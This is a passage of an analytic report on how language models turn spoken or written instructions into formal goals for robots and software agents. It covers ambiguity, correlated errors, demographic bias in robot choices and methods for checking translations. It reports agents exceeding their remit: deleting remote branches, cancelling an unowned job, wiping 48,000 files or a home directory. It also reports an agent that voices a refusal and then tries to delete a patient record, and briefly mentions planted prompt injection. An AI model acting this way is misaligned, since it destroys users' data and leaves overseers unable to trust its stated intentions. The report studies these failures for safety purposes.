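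In other cases the objects are clear but people differ in what they want done with them. "Put the mugs away" most likely means putting them in the kitchen cupboard, but one resident may keep mugs beside a desk. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) argues that almost everyone agrees on where some objects belong, while the places of others depend on the resident.

An instruction can also leave out a requirement that any person would assume. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to choose a plate for buffalo wings and should pick a microwave-safe one. The goal `(hot wings)` omits this requirement, so a planner may use a metal plate. The translator has to add the missing requirement, which it can do only if the domain records which plates are microwave-safe.

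Models often miss requirements that an instruction leaves unstated. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models in 205 simulated scenarios with such requirements, for example respecting someone's privacy. The agents could discover the requirements by exploring, but the best model passed only 48.3% of the scenarios.

### Why repeating the query does not remove a bias

A random error varies from one attempt to the next, so another attempt may correct it. A systematic error repeats each time. If a translator makes five independent attempts at an instruction with two possible readings and keeps the majority answer, the vote may correct random errors, but it will keep a systematic one.

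| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that the majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 0% | 0% |

Voting helps only if the right reading is already the more likely one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) likewise argues that more samples reinforce a model's most likely answer even when it is wrong. An average score can hide whether voting will help. A translator with an 80% chance of being right on every instruction improves to 94% with voting, but one that is always right on four fifths of instructions and always wrong on the rest stays at 80%.

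*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, gives a formula for how much correlated errors reduce the value of N attempts:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

Taking a vote among several translations may not remove an error they share, as tests in other fields show. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three runs of one model scored 77.4%, slightly below the 78.5% of a single call, because the same misreading recurred. Using different models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.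 A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that a model's wrong answers coincide more often when its reasoning mode is on. None of these tests used robot instructions, but models that have all learned that mugs belong in the kitchen will probably make the same mistake for a resident who keeps them elsewhere.

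Systematic errors can also fall mostly on a few people. Imagine a care home with 100 residents and a robot that mistranslates 5% of requests. If the errors are random, each resident can expect about five mistakes in 100 requests. If they are systematic, the average error rate is the same, but five residents might have every request mistranslated while the other 95 never notice a problem. Weiner and Korpan (2026) warn in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* that a team of robots sharing one model could repeat the same misjudgement of a person in several decisions.

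### Social bias in robot decisions

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested how a model's choices for a robot change when the prompt describes a person. The *International Journal of Social Robotics* published the 2024 preprint in 2025.

The researchers wrote 16 unfinished sentences about robot decisions. Nine required a judgement about one person, such as how far away to stand, how much to trust a co-worker or how dirty someone's office would be. The other seven required choosing which of two people should do a job or receive help. They inserted descriptions of gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age, and calculated how likely GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B were to finish each sentence with each permitted option. They treated the most likely option as the robot's decision. The calculation involves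 no random sampling, so repeating it gives the same result.

GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind, mute and paralysed people. It also assigned a probability of at least 80% to an office being dirty if the occupant had ADHD. Mistral assigned a probability of at least 70% to a "high" security risk for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people. Wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty office for a "gypsy" person but not for a Romani person, although both words refer to the same group.

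For choices between two people, the researchers averaged the results over both orders in which the people could be mentioned. The table shows the difference in probability for some of the tasks. A positive number means the model favoured the non-disabled person or the man.

| Task | GPT-3.5, non-disabled vs disabled | Mistral, non-disabled vs disabled | GPT-3.5, man vs woman | Mistral, man vs woman |
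|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask to carry a heavy box | +0.98 | −0.33 | +0.32 | −0.14 |
| Ask to cook dinner | +0.67 | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Ask to do the laundry | +0.66 | −0.25 | −0.42 | −0.13 |
| Ask to take notes | +0.30 | −0.40 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Help with hotel luggage | −0.97 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.14 |

Some of these differences may be reasonable, such as offering a wheelchair user help with luggage. But GPT-3.5 favored non-disabled people for cooking over people with nearly any disability, even though deafness, for example, doesn't prevent someone from cooking. Mistral favored disabled people in every request for work, so replacing one model with another could change who gets asked.

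Azeem and colleagues do not think a robot should treat everyone identically. Both models they tested tended to assign low rescue priority to socially dominant groups, which the researchers consider mostly positive because other groups are often more vulnerable in disasters.

In a separate test, the researchers asked four chatbots to rate whether various tasks were acceptable. All four accepted a task that involved moving people's mobility aids away from them, although the prompt did not indicate that the owners had agreed. The need for consent is another limit that most people would assume. In a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, Lindahl (2025) wrote that every tested model was prone to discrimination and failed critical safety checks. That summary merges two tests that used largely different models.

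### From a prompt to a working robot

These results show that a description of a person can change a model's choice, but not how often a working robot would discriminate. The study involved no robot, and every prompt included a personal characteristic. The sentences also forced a choice, leaving no option to request more information or treat the characteristic as irrelevant. In a real system, a fixed rule about how far to stand from people could override the model's answer.

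Personal details can reach a translator even if its designers never intended this. Azeem and colleagues mention a user who tells a robot to take the orders for "the Chinese customer". A camera system can also add them. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model described 3,346 street scenes and mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times, although the prompt hadn't asked for it.

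Their study, which shares an author with the earlier one, is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. They took 3,157 written descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross, added personal details about the pedestrian and asked models whether the car should stop. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen-3 chose to stop in 92% of scenes when the text gave no personal details, 61% when the pedestrian was female and 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped in 95% of scenes when the pedestrian was labelled "paralysed" and in at least 99.6% for every other disability label. For GPT-4o, most differences were not statistically significant. Some of the significant ones were only about half a percentage point, since a test with thousands of scenes can detect differences too small to matter much in practice.

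The newer results therefore vary greatly by model, and the largest one tested showed little bias on this task. GPT-3.5's numbers may not apply to current models, but the problem may still exist. No one appears to have repeated the original household and workplace prompts on the leading models of late 2026. Results also depend on how a test poses its question. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the face in each photo and still found demographic differences in five models, but the size of those differences depended heavily on the task.

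### Ambiguous instructions in a kitchen

Ivanova and colleagues built AmbiK to test whether a robot's language model can identify which gaps in an instruction require a question. It contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear and an ambiguous version. In one pair, the clear instruction is to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, and the ambiguous one mentions only "a mug" when the kitchen has both a ceramic and a glass one. Language models drafted the tasks, and people checked them.

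The researchers sorted the ambiguous tasks by how the robot should resolve them. In 42% of the tasks, the answer depends on the person's preference, so the robot should ask. In 42.5% the robot should use common sense, and in 15.5% it should use knowledge of kitchen safety. The table shows how often four combinations of model and method asked for help. KnowNo and LofreeCP are statistical rules for deciding when to ask.

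| Model and method | Clear tasks | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal under AmbiK's scoring | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with KnowNo | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with LofreeCP | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama-3-8B with KnowNo | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| Llama-2-7B with LofreeCP | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

None of these combinations asked noticeably more often when a question was needed. GPT-4 with LofreeCP asked least often about preferences, the only category that required a question. These models are old. AmbiK also gives each task one correct interpretation, so it excludes requests such as "Bring me something sweet" that several answers would satisfy.

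Dutta and colleagues tested newer models on text tasks, including translating questions into database queries, which resembles writing a formal goal. A simulated user revealed a preference only if the model asked about it or got it wrong. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.89 wrong assumptions per conversation. Telling the model to ask when a request was ambiguous cut this to 0.34, but repeated questions rose from 0.03 to 0.99 per conversation, and the model also asked many irrelevant ones. The share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no needless questions fell from 36% to 17%. A prompt refined on examples of both kinds of mistake raised the share to 45%.

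Agents that can change data are also prone to acting too soon. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents using software tools changed data before asking for clarification in 38.8% of 495 runs with ambiguous tasks. On clear tasks, the rate of needless questions ranged from 2.6% to 17.3%, depending on the model.

### How much a translator should assume

An agent has to make some assumptions to be useful. Plans in AmbiK average 7.4 actions, in kitchens with about 23 objects besides the appliances, so asking about every open detail could take longer than doing the task. People don't expect this of each other either. Ivanova and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs. Washing the vegetables for a salad can go unsaid, so a person who wants them unwashed is responsible for saying so. Ivanova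 and colleagues also cite figures that put clarifications at only about 11% of exchanges when one person is following another's instructions.

This argument is strongest when nearly everyone would fill the gap in the same way. It is much weaker for preferences, where the most common answer may still be wrong for many people. The seriousness of a mistake also matters. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) assigns a penalty of 5 to acting on an ambiguous instruction and 1 to asking about a clear one. Those numbers are a designer's judgement, and a robot about to throw something away would need a higher penalty for acting on an ambiguous instruction than one choosing a mug.

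Common sense and prejudice are also hard to separate in a model. Both "wash the vegetables" and "a person with ADHD has a dirty office" are associations from training text, so telling a model to rely less on stereotypes may also remove useful associations. Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal details from the input, because the models they tested tended to stop more often without them. This should work for decisions such as whether to let a pedestrian cross. But a rescue robot may need to know that someone uses a wheelchair, so the developer has to decide which details the translator receives for each task.

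## What translation errors do in deployed agents

If a chatbot misunderstands a question, the user can ignore the wrong answer, but an agent may act on a misunderstanding before anyone notices. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) points out that such agents' mistakes have lasting consequences because they act on the world instead of just describing it. Asking again may produce a better answer but won't restore a file the agent has already deleted.

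### How an error spreads

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, and programmers often keep some on their own machines and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

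Later components were unlikely to catch the mistake. A server will normally carry out a valid delete command from an authorised account, and it never receives the sentence that led to the command.

Systems with several agents can lose the user's wording even earlier. In Claude Code, a lead agent can delegate part of a task to a subagent. Anthropic explains that the lead agent's instruction then replaces the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. If the lead agent turns "clean up" into "delete these 40 remote branches", the subagent receives an instruction the user never gave.

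An agent's records may show success even when the model has mistranslated the instruction. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a test in which a language model directed Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, by calling small programs. After a grasp, the program might return the message "I picked up the object". This confirms the grasp, but not that Spot picked up the object the user wanted. If a user asked for the children's shoes to go on the rack and the model selected the adults' shoes, every program could still report success.

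A success rate based on such reports measures only the executor's performance. In the earlier example, the translator is faithful 96% of the time and the executor achieves 99% of the goals it receives. If the unfaithful goals are as easy to achieve as the faithful ones, the log will show 99% success, although only about 95% of instructions turn out as intended.

Attackers can also cause such errors deliberately, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

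### Fifty instructions a day

An error rate that looks small in a test can mean daily mistakes in regular use. Suppose a translator is faithful 96% of the time, roughly the best score in the test by Balyo and colleagues, and receives 50 instructions a day. It will make 50 × 0.04 = 2 errors a day on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

so only about one day in eight will be free of errors.

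Most of these errors may be harmless. But if one in a hundred does permanent damage, two errors a day will cause permanent damage about once every 50 days. For a 99% chance of an error-free day, the translator could make only about one error per 5,000 instructions, or be faithful about 99.98% of the time. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 test instructions without an error, whereas Balyo and colleagues tested 90.

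Correlation between errors leaves the average at two a day but changes how they are spread over time. Suppose five robots share a translator, and each instruction goes to all five. The translator always gives the same output for the same sentence, so the five robots all get it right or all get it wrong. Fifty instructions a day then amount to ten independent ones. In the extreme case, all fifty succeed or fail together.

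| How the errors occur | Average errors per day | Chance of at least one error in a day | Average errors on a day that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2 | 87% | 2.3 |
| In groups of five | 2 | 34% | 6 |
| All 50 together | 2 | 4% | 50 |

Correlation between errors therefore makes bad days rarer but much worse. It also makes a short trial less informative. If all 50 instructions fail together on 4% of days, a week-long trial has a 75% chance of showing no errors. If errors were independent and occurred at the same rate, a week without any would be almost impossible.

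Errors can also repeat daily, as when staff give the same 50 instructions every day and the translator always gets the same two wrong. These errors are easier to fix once someone notices them, because only two translations need correcting. But whoever notices them may not be able to fix them, especially when the errors affect particular people, as the discriminatory choices described earlier would.

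### Where such agents are in use

In several current robots, a language model directs a separate model that controls movement. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes Google DeepMind's version, in which a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, receives the user's instruction, works out the steps and tracks progress. A vision-language-action model carries out the movements. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* gives the example of "clean up the table" for an earlier version. The reasoning model turns this request into a plan, then calls the robot's own control software, a specialised grasping model or a vision-language-action model.

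According to Parada, the new system can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. If a task took 300 decisions and each had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, 74% of tasks would be completed without a mistake. The system can correct itself when a step fails, so its real success rate could be higher. But the model that interprets the instruction also determines when the task is finished. If it has misinterpreted "clean up" as "throw everything away", it may count an empty table as a success.

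In July 2026, developers could use the reasoning model, but only early-access partners could use the models that control movement. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* shows Spot fetching popcorn on request, but this is a demonstration. Boston Dynamics calls its own test with an earlier model experimental.

Abdullahi (2026), in *Google, Boston Dynamics Teach Robot Dog 'Spot' to See, Think, and Act*, reports that a related product, a Gemini-powered inspection tool, went live for all enrolled Boston Dynamics customers on April 8, 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) developed the underlying model's ability to read industrial gauges after working with Boston Dynamics. Because the tool mainly interprets images of equipment, its release is weak evidence about how well such models turn open-ended requests into goals.

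Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that on several individual and team plans, the software agent no longer asks the user to approve each action by default. An automatic check blocks some actions, but if the agent mistranslates an instruction and the check misses the resulting action, the agent can change files or contact a server before a person has seen the mistake.

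Industrial control seems to be at an earlier stage. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype built with smart factories in mind and tested on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. GPT-4o turned a written description into code that specified the target and obstacles. A program called Dionysos then designed a controller that was mathematically guaranteed to reach the specified target and avoid the specified obstacles, if its model of the vehicle was sound.

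That guarantee covers only the obstacles in the code. If GPT-4o writes O′ instead of O, the vehicle will avoid everything in O′ but may drive through any part of O that O′ leaves out. In one of the researchers' examples, the code misrepresented the obstacles and the program computed an incorrect path.

In tests by Bayat and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote correct code for 34 of 60 instructions. None of the 26 failures was a syntax error, and without a checking step the system ran the wrong code. When the researchers added a second GPT-4o agent to check the code, the number of correct results rose to 39 and the checker blocked most of the remaining errors. They report an 80% success rate for this version, but they worded each of 20 problems in three ways and counted a problem as solved if any of the three wordings worked. The success rate for a single instruction was 65% (39 of 60).

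### Other documented mistakes

In another case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent mapped a request to the wrong target. A user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a group of shared computers. The agent listed the jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The job existed and the command was valid, but the name match did not establish that this was the job the user meant, or even that it belonged to the user. SHRDLU would have said that it did not know which one the user meant if it had three pyramids to choose from.

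An agent can also understand the request but make a mistake in grounding it. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a summary of a TechRadar report from September 2026, describes an agent that had to rebuild a testing environment containing junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. The agent reportedly treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes, which would have given a person watching the screen little chance to stop it. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. Developers discussing the case online criticised the lack of a remote backup, which could have made the mistake reversible.

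Boston Dynamics' test of its robot Spot had less serious consequences, but it shows that the result of even a clear instruction depends on how engineers describe the robot's tools, in text the user never sees. The engineers first gave the language model short descriptions, such as "take a picture", but these did not produce the behaviour they expected. They had to explain that the camera on the gripper was the best one to use on arrival, and that the front cameras were too low to show what was on a raised surface. Small changes in wording produced noticeably better results.

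### Readable steps or direct control

Designers disagree about whether an agent should put its goal or plan in readable form. Sundarsingh and colleagues noted that a readable goal or plan helps people locate errors. If a robot goes to the wrong room, people can read its goal to see whether the translation was at fault.

The argument against translating instructions into symbolic goals is that every translation can lose information. If someone says "put the glass down gently, like this" and demonstrates, a proposition such as "the robot has put down the glass" leaves out both the gentleness and the gesture. A vision-language-action model can receive the sentence and the camera images together, so it does not have to reduce the request to a fixed set of symbols.

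In *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures*, Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues (2025) tested part of this dispute by comparing two designs. In the direct design, a language model turned each instruction into a structured record of the speaker's intent, the action and the objects. In the two-step design, the model rewrote the instruction in simple English, and a conventional parser with explicit grammar rules produced the record. The researchers expected the two-step design to do at least as well as the direct one, and considered it more explainable because people can read the grammar.

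The instructions were variations on sentences such as "put the mug left of the banana", with polite phrasing, hesitations, self-corrections and speech-recognition errors. The researchers trained two small Llama-2 models, with and without a list of the robot's actions and object properties in the prompt. The table uses their results for about 2,000 test instructions. A record counts as wrong if it doesn't match the correct actions and descriptions to the correct objects.

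| Model | Direct: well-formed records | Direct: wrong among these | Two-step: sentences parsed | Two-step: wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, no list | 99.6% | 13% | 55% | 19% |
| Larger, no list | 99.96% | 11% | 64% | 18% |
| Larger, with list | 99.9% | 6% | 74% | 5% |

The smaller model with a list is not comparable, because most of its direct outputs were malformed and GPT-4 tried to repair them.

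The direct design produced far more correct records, which supports the claim that an extra translation step can lose information. Most of the two-step design's additional failures were visible because the robot could report that it had not understood. But the grammar did not make the remaining records more reliable. With the best model, about one in twenty of them was wrong in either design, and without the list the two-step design was worse.

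The grammar was more useful when the researchers added actions and properties that weren't in the training data. In the direct design, every record from the larger model with a list was well-formed, but only 3% were correct. In the two-step design, none were correct, but the parser rejected 65% of the sentences. A robot would also reject any record that named an action it didn't have, so not all of the direct design's mistakes would make it move.

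These results come from small, old models, and newer ones could probably rewrite instructions in simple English much more reliably. The researchers started from sentences that the grammar could already parse, so a suitable rewording always existed. This also meant the test could not include requests that the robot's symbols could not express, where direct control should have its biggest advantage.

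Sarathy and colleagues built two designs that both produced a readable record. They did not test direct control, leaving a fully end-to-end system for future work. The tests by Li and colleagues, described earlier, are more relevant to direct control because the vision-language-action models they tested often chose the wrong cube or destination when the pictures and wording were unfamiliar. Even without a written goal, these models misunderstood instructions, and engineers had no goal to inspect.

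In the simulated vehicle test by Bayat and colleagues, GPT-4o got 7 of 60 instructions right when it had to solve the control problem itself, compared with 34 when it wrote code for Dionysos. But GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so this result is weak evidence about models trained specifically to control robots.

The evidence that readable steps help people is also limited. Sarathy and colleagues assumed that explicit grammars are more explainable and did not measure how quickly anyone found a fault. Willison (2025) quotes an account of Claude Code deleting most of the files on a user's Mac. The user later found a delete command in the log that listed three project folders and then `~/`, the user's entire home directory. From the log, it was easy to identify the command that did the damage, but not to tell why the model had added `~/`. To prevent the damage, a person or program would have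 had to read the command before it ran.

Readable text is also less useful if it doesn't determine what the agent does. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run, the agent wrote that this would be unethical and illegal, then repeatedly read the database and finally tried to run code to delete the record. The researchers saw similar behaviour in several models from 2024. Anyone who read only the refusal would have thought the record was safe. A planner that receives a formula avoids this problem because it uses the same formula that people can read.

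Some robots combine readable steps with direct control. In Google DeepMind's (2025) system, a reasoning model sends the motor model a natural-language instruction for each step, and the motor model can output its reasoning in words. An engineer can check whether "put the cup on the top shelf" is the right next step. But the motor model still has to identify the intended cup and shelf, and its stated reasoning may not match what the arm then does.

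## Checking that a translation means what was said

Checking that a formal goal means what the instruction said is much harder than checking its syntax, and most methods for checking meaning rely on a language model, as the translation did.

### Grammar and vocabulary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) uses a parser to work out which tokens the grammar of temporal logic allows next. It sets every other token's score to minus infinity, which gives those tokens zero probability. This cuts the model's choice from about 32,000 tokens to at most 20. After an opening bracket, for example, the model can write a proposition or "¬" but not a closing bracket.

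With 2,000 training examples, the system translated more than 99% of sentences correctly on each of three datasets. When English and colleagues trained it on two datasets and tested it on the third, accuracy was 63%, 41% or 21%, depending on which one they left out. The formulas were still grammatically valid. In that experiment, accuracy was only 48% to 73% even on the two datasets it was trained on, so the unfamiliar sentences don't explain the whole drop.

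Rabiei and colleagues avoid syntax errors by having the model write Python code instead of a formula. The code calls functions such as `ltl_and` and `ltl_eventually`, and running it produces the formula. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again. None of their 45 robot tasks failed because of syntax, but the results for GPT-4o-mini on 15 tasks with ordering constraints show a drawback.

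| Method | Correct | Wrong meaning | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method that writes the formula directly | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Code that builds the formula | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The code method had nine fewer syntax failures but only two more correct results. It also had seven more results with the wrong meaning, which a robot may carry out. The larger GPT-4o got all 15 tasks right with the code method, so a better model can avoid this problem.

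Andresel and colleagues found a similar gap between syntax and meaning. When they put the grammar in the prompt for Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and blocked invalid tokens, the share of well-formed formulas rose from 51% to 86%, but the share of correct ones fell from 31% to 27%. Adding similar requirements and their translations to the prompt then raised the correct share to 67%. Examples of what sentences mean seem to have helped the model more than the rules of the notation did.

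A vocabulary check catches invented objects by comparing the names in a goal with a list. A type check also tests how the goal uses each name. If the domain defines `in` as a relation between a box and a place, the type check will reject `(in storage red_box)` because the box and the place are in the wrong order. But `(in blue_box storage)` passes both checks, even if the person asked for the red box.

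A vocabulary check also doesn't show whether the list contains the propositions needed to express the instruction. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, translated sections of Virginia's driving law using a list of 352 propositions that another language model had written. One section describes several forms of aggressive driving, including speeding and following too closely. The system translated it as G ¬ego_aggressive_driving, meaning that the car never drives aggressively. That proposition is on the list, so the formula passes the check even though someone still has to define aggressive driving.

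### Contradictions

A satisfiability check is more useful when it covers several requirements together, since they can contradict each other even if some behaviour meets each one alone. Andresel and colleagues give three examples: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. Together they become

G (request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

Any two of these parts can hold together, but all three cannot. The last part ensures that there is a request, the first then requires a grant, and the middle part rules that grant out. The checker reports the contradiction and identifies a group of conflicting parts.

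The researchers then reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", and the model mistranslated it as G ¬request, meaning that nobody ever makes a request. This contradicts F request, the requirement that someone makes a request, so the checker still found a conflict. Without that requirement, the wrong formula would have passed. With the wording "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each requirement correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". This removed the contradiction from the combined formula, although the original requirements still conflict.

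The system also sends conflicts back to the language model to resolve, which makes sense when the translation caused them. But in this case the person's own requirements contradict each other, so the model could resolve the conflict only by changing what the person asked for.

### Testing whether two formulas mean the same thing

The equivalence test described earlier looks for a behaviour that satisfies one formula but not the other (A ∧ ¬B or B ∧ ¬A). It can also compare two candidate translations when no reference formula exists. Any behaviour it finds is an example that a person can judge without reading logic.

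Take the instruction "do not enter until the alarm is off". Let e mean that the robot is in the room and o that the alarm is off. Two possible translations are

A = ¬e U o

B = (¬e U o) ∨ G ¬e

A requires the alarm to be off at some point, because the LTL operator "until" includes that condition. B is the "weak until" mentioned earlier, which a robot can also satisfy by staying outside forever.

Everything that satisfies A also satisfies B, so no behaviour satisfies A ∧ ¬B. A behaviour that satisfies B but not A must satisfy G ¬e, since that is the only part of B that A lacks. And if the robot never enters, A is true whenever the alarm is off at any point, so A can be false only if the alarm is never off. Therefore

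B ∧ ¬A ≡ G ¬e ∧ G ¬o

The formulas disagree only when the alarm rings forever and the robot never enters. A program could ask the user, "If the alarm never stops and the robot stays outside, has it followed your instruction?" Most people would probably say yes, which would rule out A.

The choice between A and B can change what the robot does. If the robot can switch off the alarm, a planner given A may send it to do so, because A requires the alarm to stop. If the robot cannot control the alarm, the planner cannot guarantee A and may report that the task is impossible. Under B, the robot can simply wait outside.

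But comparing A and B will not reveal a mistake they share. Suppose the alarm stops for a moment and then starts again. Both formulas let the robot walk in while the alarm is ringing, because they restrict the robot only until the alarm is first off. A third translation, C = G (e → o), allows the robot to be in the room only while the alarm is off.

| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm stops for good, then the robot enters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
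| The alarm never stops and the robot stays outside | No | Yes | Yes |
| The alarm stops and restarts, and the robot enters while it is ringing | Yes | Yes | No |
| The alarm rings from the start and the robot enters at once | No | No | No |

### Comparing several candidates automatically

NeuroSTAR, the system that Saha and colleagues built, applies this test to four translations of the same instruction. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each write two, one with little randomness and one with more. For the formula φ₁, the system looks for behaviours that satisfy

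φ₁ ∧ ¬(φ₂ ∨ φ₃ ∨ φ₄)  or  (φ₂ ∨ φ₃ ∨ φ₄) ∧ ¬φ₁

The left-hand expression matches behaviours that only φ₁ accepts, and the right-hand one matches those that φ₁ rejects but another formula accepts. The system chooses up to five short examples of each and asks Kimi K2.5 whether they fit the instruction. Each model then receives all four formulas and the verdicts on its own, and revises it. The loop normally ends when the formulas agree or nearly agree. The idea is that a language model can judge one concrete example more easily than write a complete formula.

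The table compares the system's score with the average score of the same models when they make a single attempt with the same examples in the prompt. A formula counts as correct if it is equivalent to the reference.

| Test set | Single attempt | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions, all | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| Robot instructions, ambiguous ones removed | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| Synthetic patterns, all | 76.5% | 75.8% |
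| Synthetic patterns, ambiguous ones removed | 97.4% | 100% |
| Requirements from nl2spec | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Navigation commands | 89.7% | 94.1% |

The gains are small. On the 84 unambiguous robot instructions, three percentage points is two or three formulas. One reason is that the models rarely disagreed. For 85 of all 98 robot instructions, the four initial formulas had the same meaning, so there were no differences to compare.

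Removing ambiguous sentences made a bigger difference than the comparison did. In a typical case, it was unclear whether "first go to the dock, then go to the lab" forbids visiting the lab before the dock. The researchers removed 60 such sentences, almost a third of the two sets, so the scores near 100% apply only to sentences they considered clear.

The driving laws were a harder test. They averaged 273 words and had no reference formulas. The four initial formulas for each section agreed in only a quarter of the 108 sections. After refinement, the system settled on a formula for 107, one of which was trivially true. For each of the other 106, the researchers generated one short example that broke the formula, and they judged that the example also broke the law in 89 cases (84%).

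This test can reveal a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that leaves out part of the law. If a section bans both speeding and tailgating and the formula bans only speeding, every example that breaks the formula also breaks the law, so the formula passes. Saha and colleagues describe the test as a necessary condition for correctness and do not present it as proof.

### Back-translation, agreement and critics

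Another common check is to have a language model translate the formula back into plain language, then compare the result with the instruction. Clark and Katz (2026) point out in *FOL-Proof* that this return translation can preserve an error from the first translation. For example, a model might turn formula A back into "stay outside until the alarm is off", which closely matches the instruction because the English word "until" can mean either A or B. A more useful version would be "the alarm must be off at some point, and the robot must stay outside before then".

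Clark and Katz tested several such checks on formulas in first-order logic, which describes facts about all or some objects but has no operators for time. They took correct formulas and made one change to each, such as removing a "not" or swapping "all" and "some". The table gives the share of correct formulas that each check accepted, then the share of altered ones that it rejected. LongFaithCheck contains long sentences that the researchers designed to be difficult.

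| Check | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English and back to a formula | 90.3% / 22.0% | 94.2% / 16.0% | 0.9% / 98.8% |
| Back-translation compared with the sentence, clause by clause | 53.0% / 86.3% | 97.7% / 97.6% | 59.1% / 68.4% |
| One model as judge | 80.1% / 97.8% | 94.6% / 98.4% | 98.8% / 49.9% |
| Majority of three models | 99.4% / 61.1% | 97.1% / 64.9% | 99.9% / 26.8% |

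The round trip in the first row starts from the formula and never uses the original sentence, so an accurate back-translator will return a wrong formula unchanged and the formula will pass. On the long sentences, almost no formulas came back unchanged, whether or not they were correct.

The majority vote missed more errors than the best single judge, probably because the other two judges approved almost everything. All three were small models, with at most about eight billion parameters each, and current leading models would probably do much better. But the result shows that adding judges can make a check weaker.

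Agreement among several translations is also weak evidence if the models share a bias. The equivalence test counts agreement more accurately, because it recognises formulas that look different but mean the same, but it doesn't make the models' errors independent. When all four of NeuroSTAR's formulas are equivalent, the system accepts them without sending them to a judge. Saha and colleagues chose this rule because they found that the models were much more likely to all be right than to all make the same mistake. This is reasonable on average, but it gives no protection when the models do make the same mistake.

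A critic is a model that reviews a translation, and it may be the same model that wrote it. In *AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 translated an instruction into a formula, read the resulting plan as a timed list of rooms, and revised the formula if the plan looked wrong. In one simulated house, this raised the success rate from 59.5% to 82.5% over 200 tests. GPT-4 must therefore have been able to recognise many of its mistakes once it saw their consequences.

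Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, use a critic to repair plans. For a tea-making task their system writes

F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve

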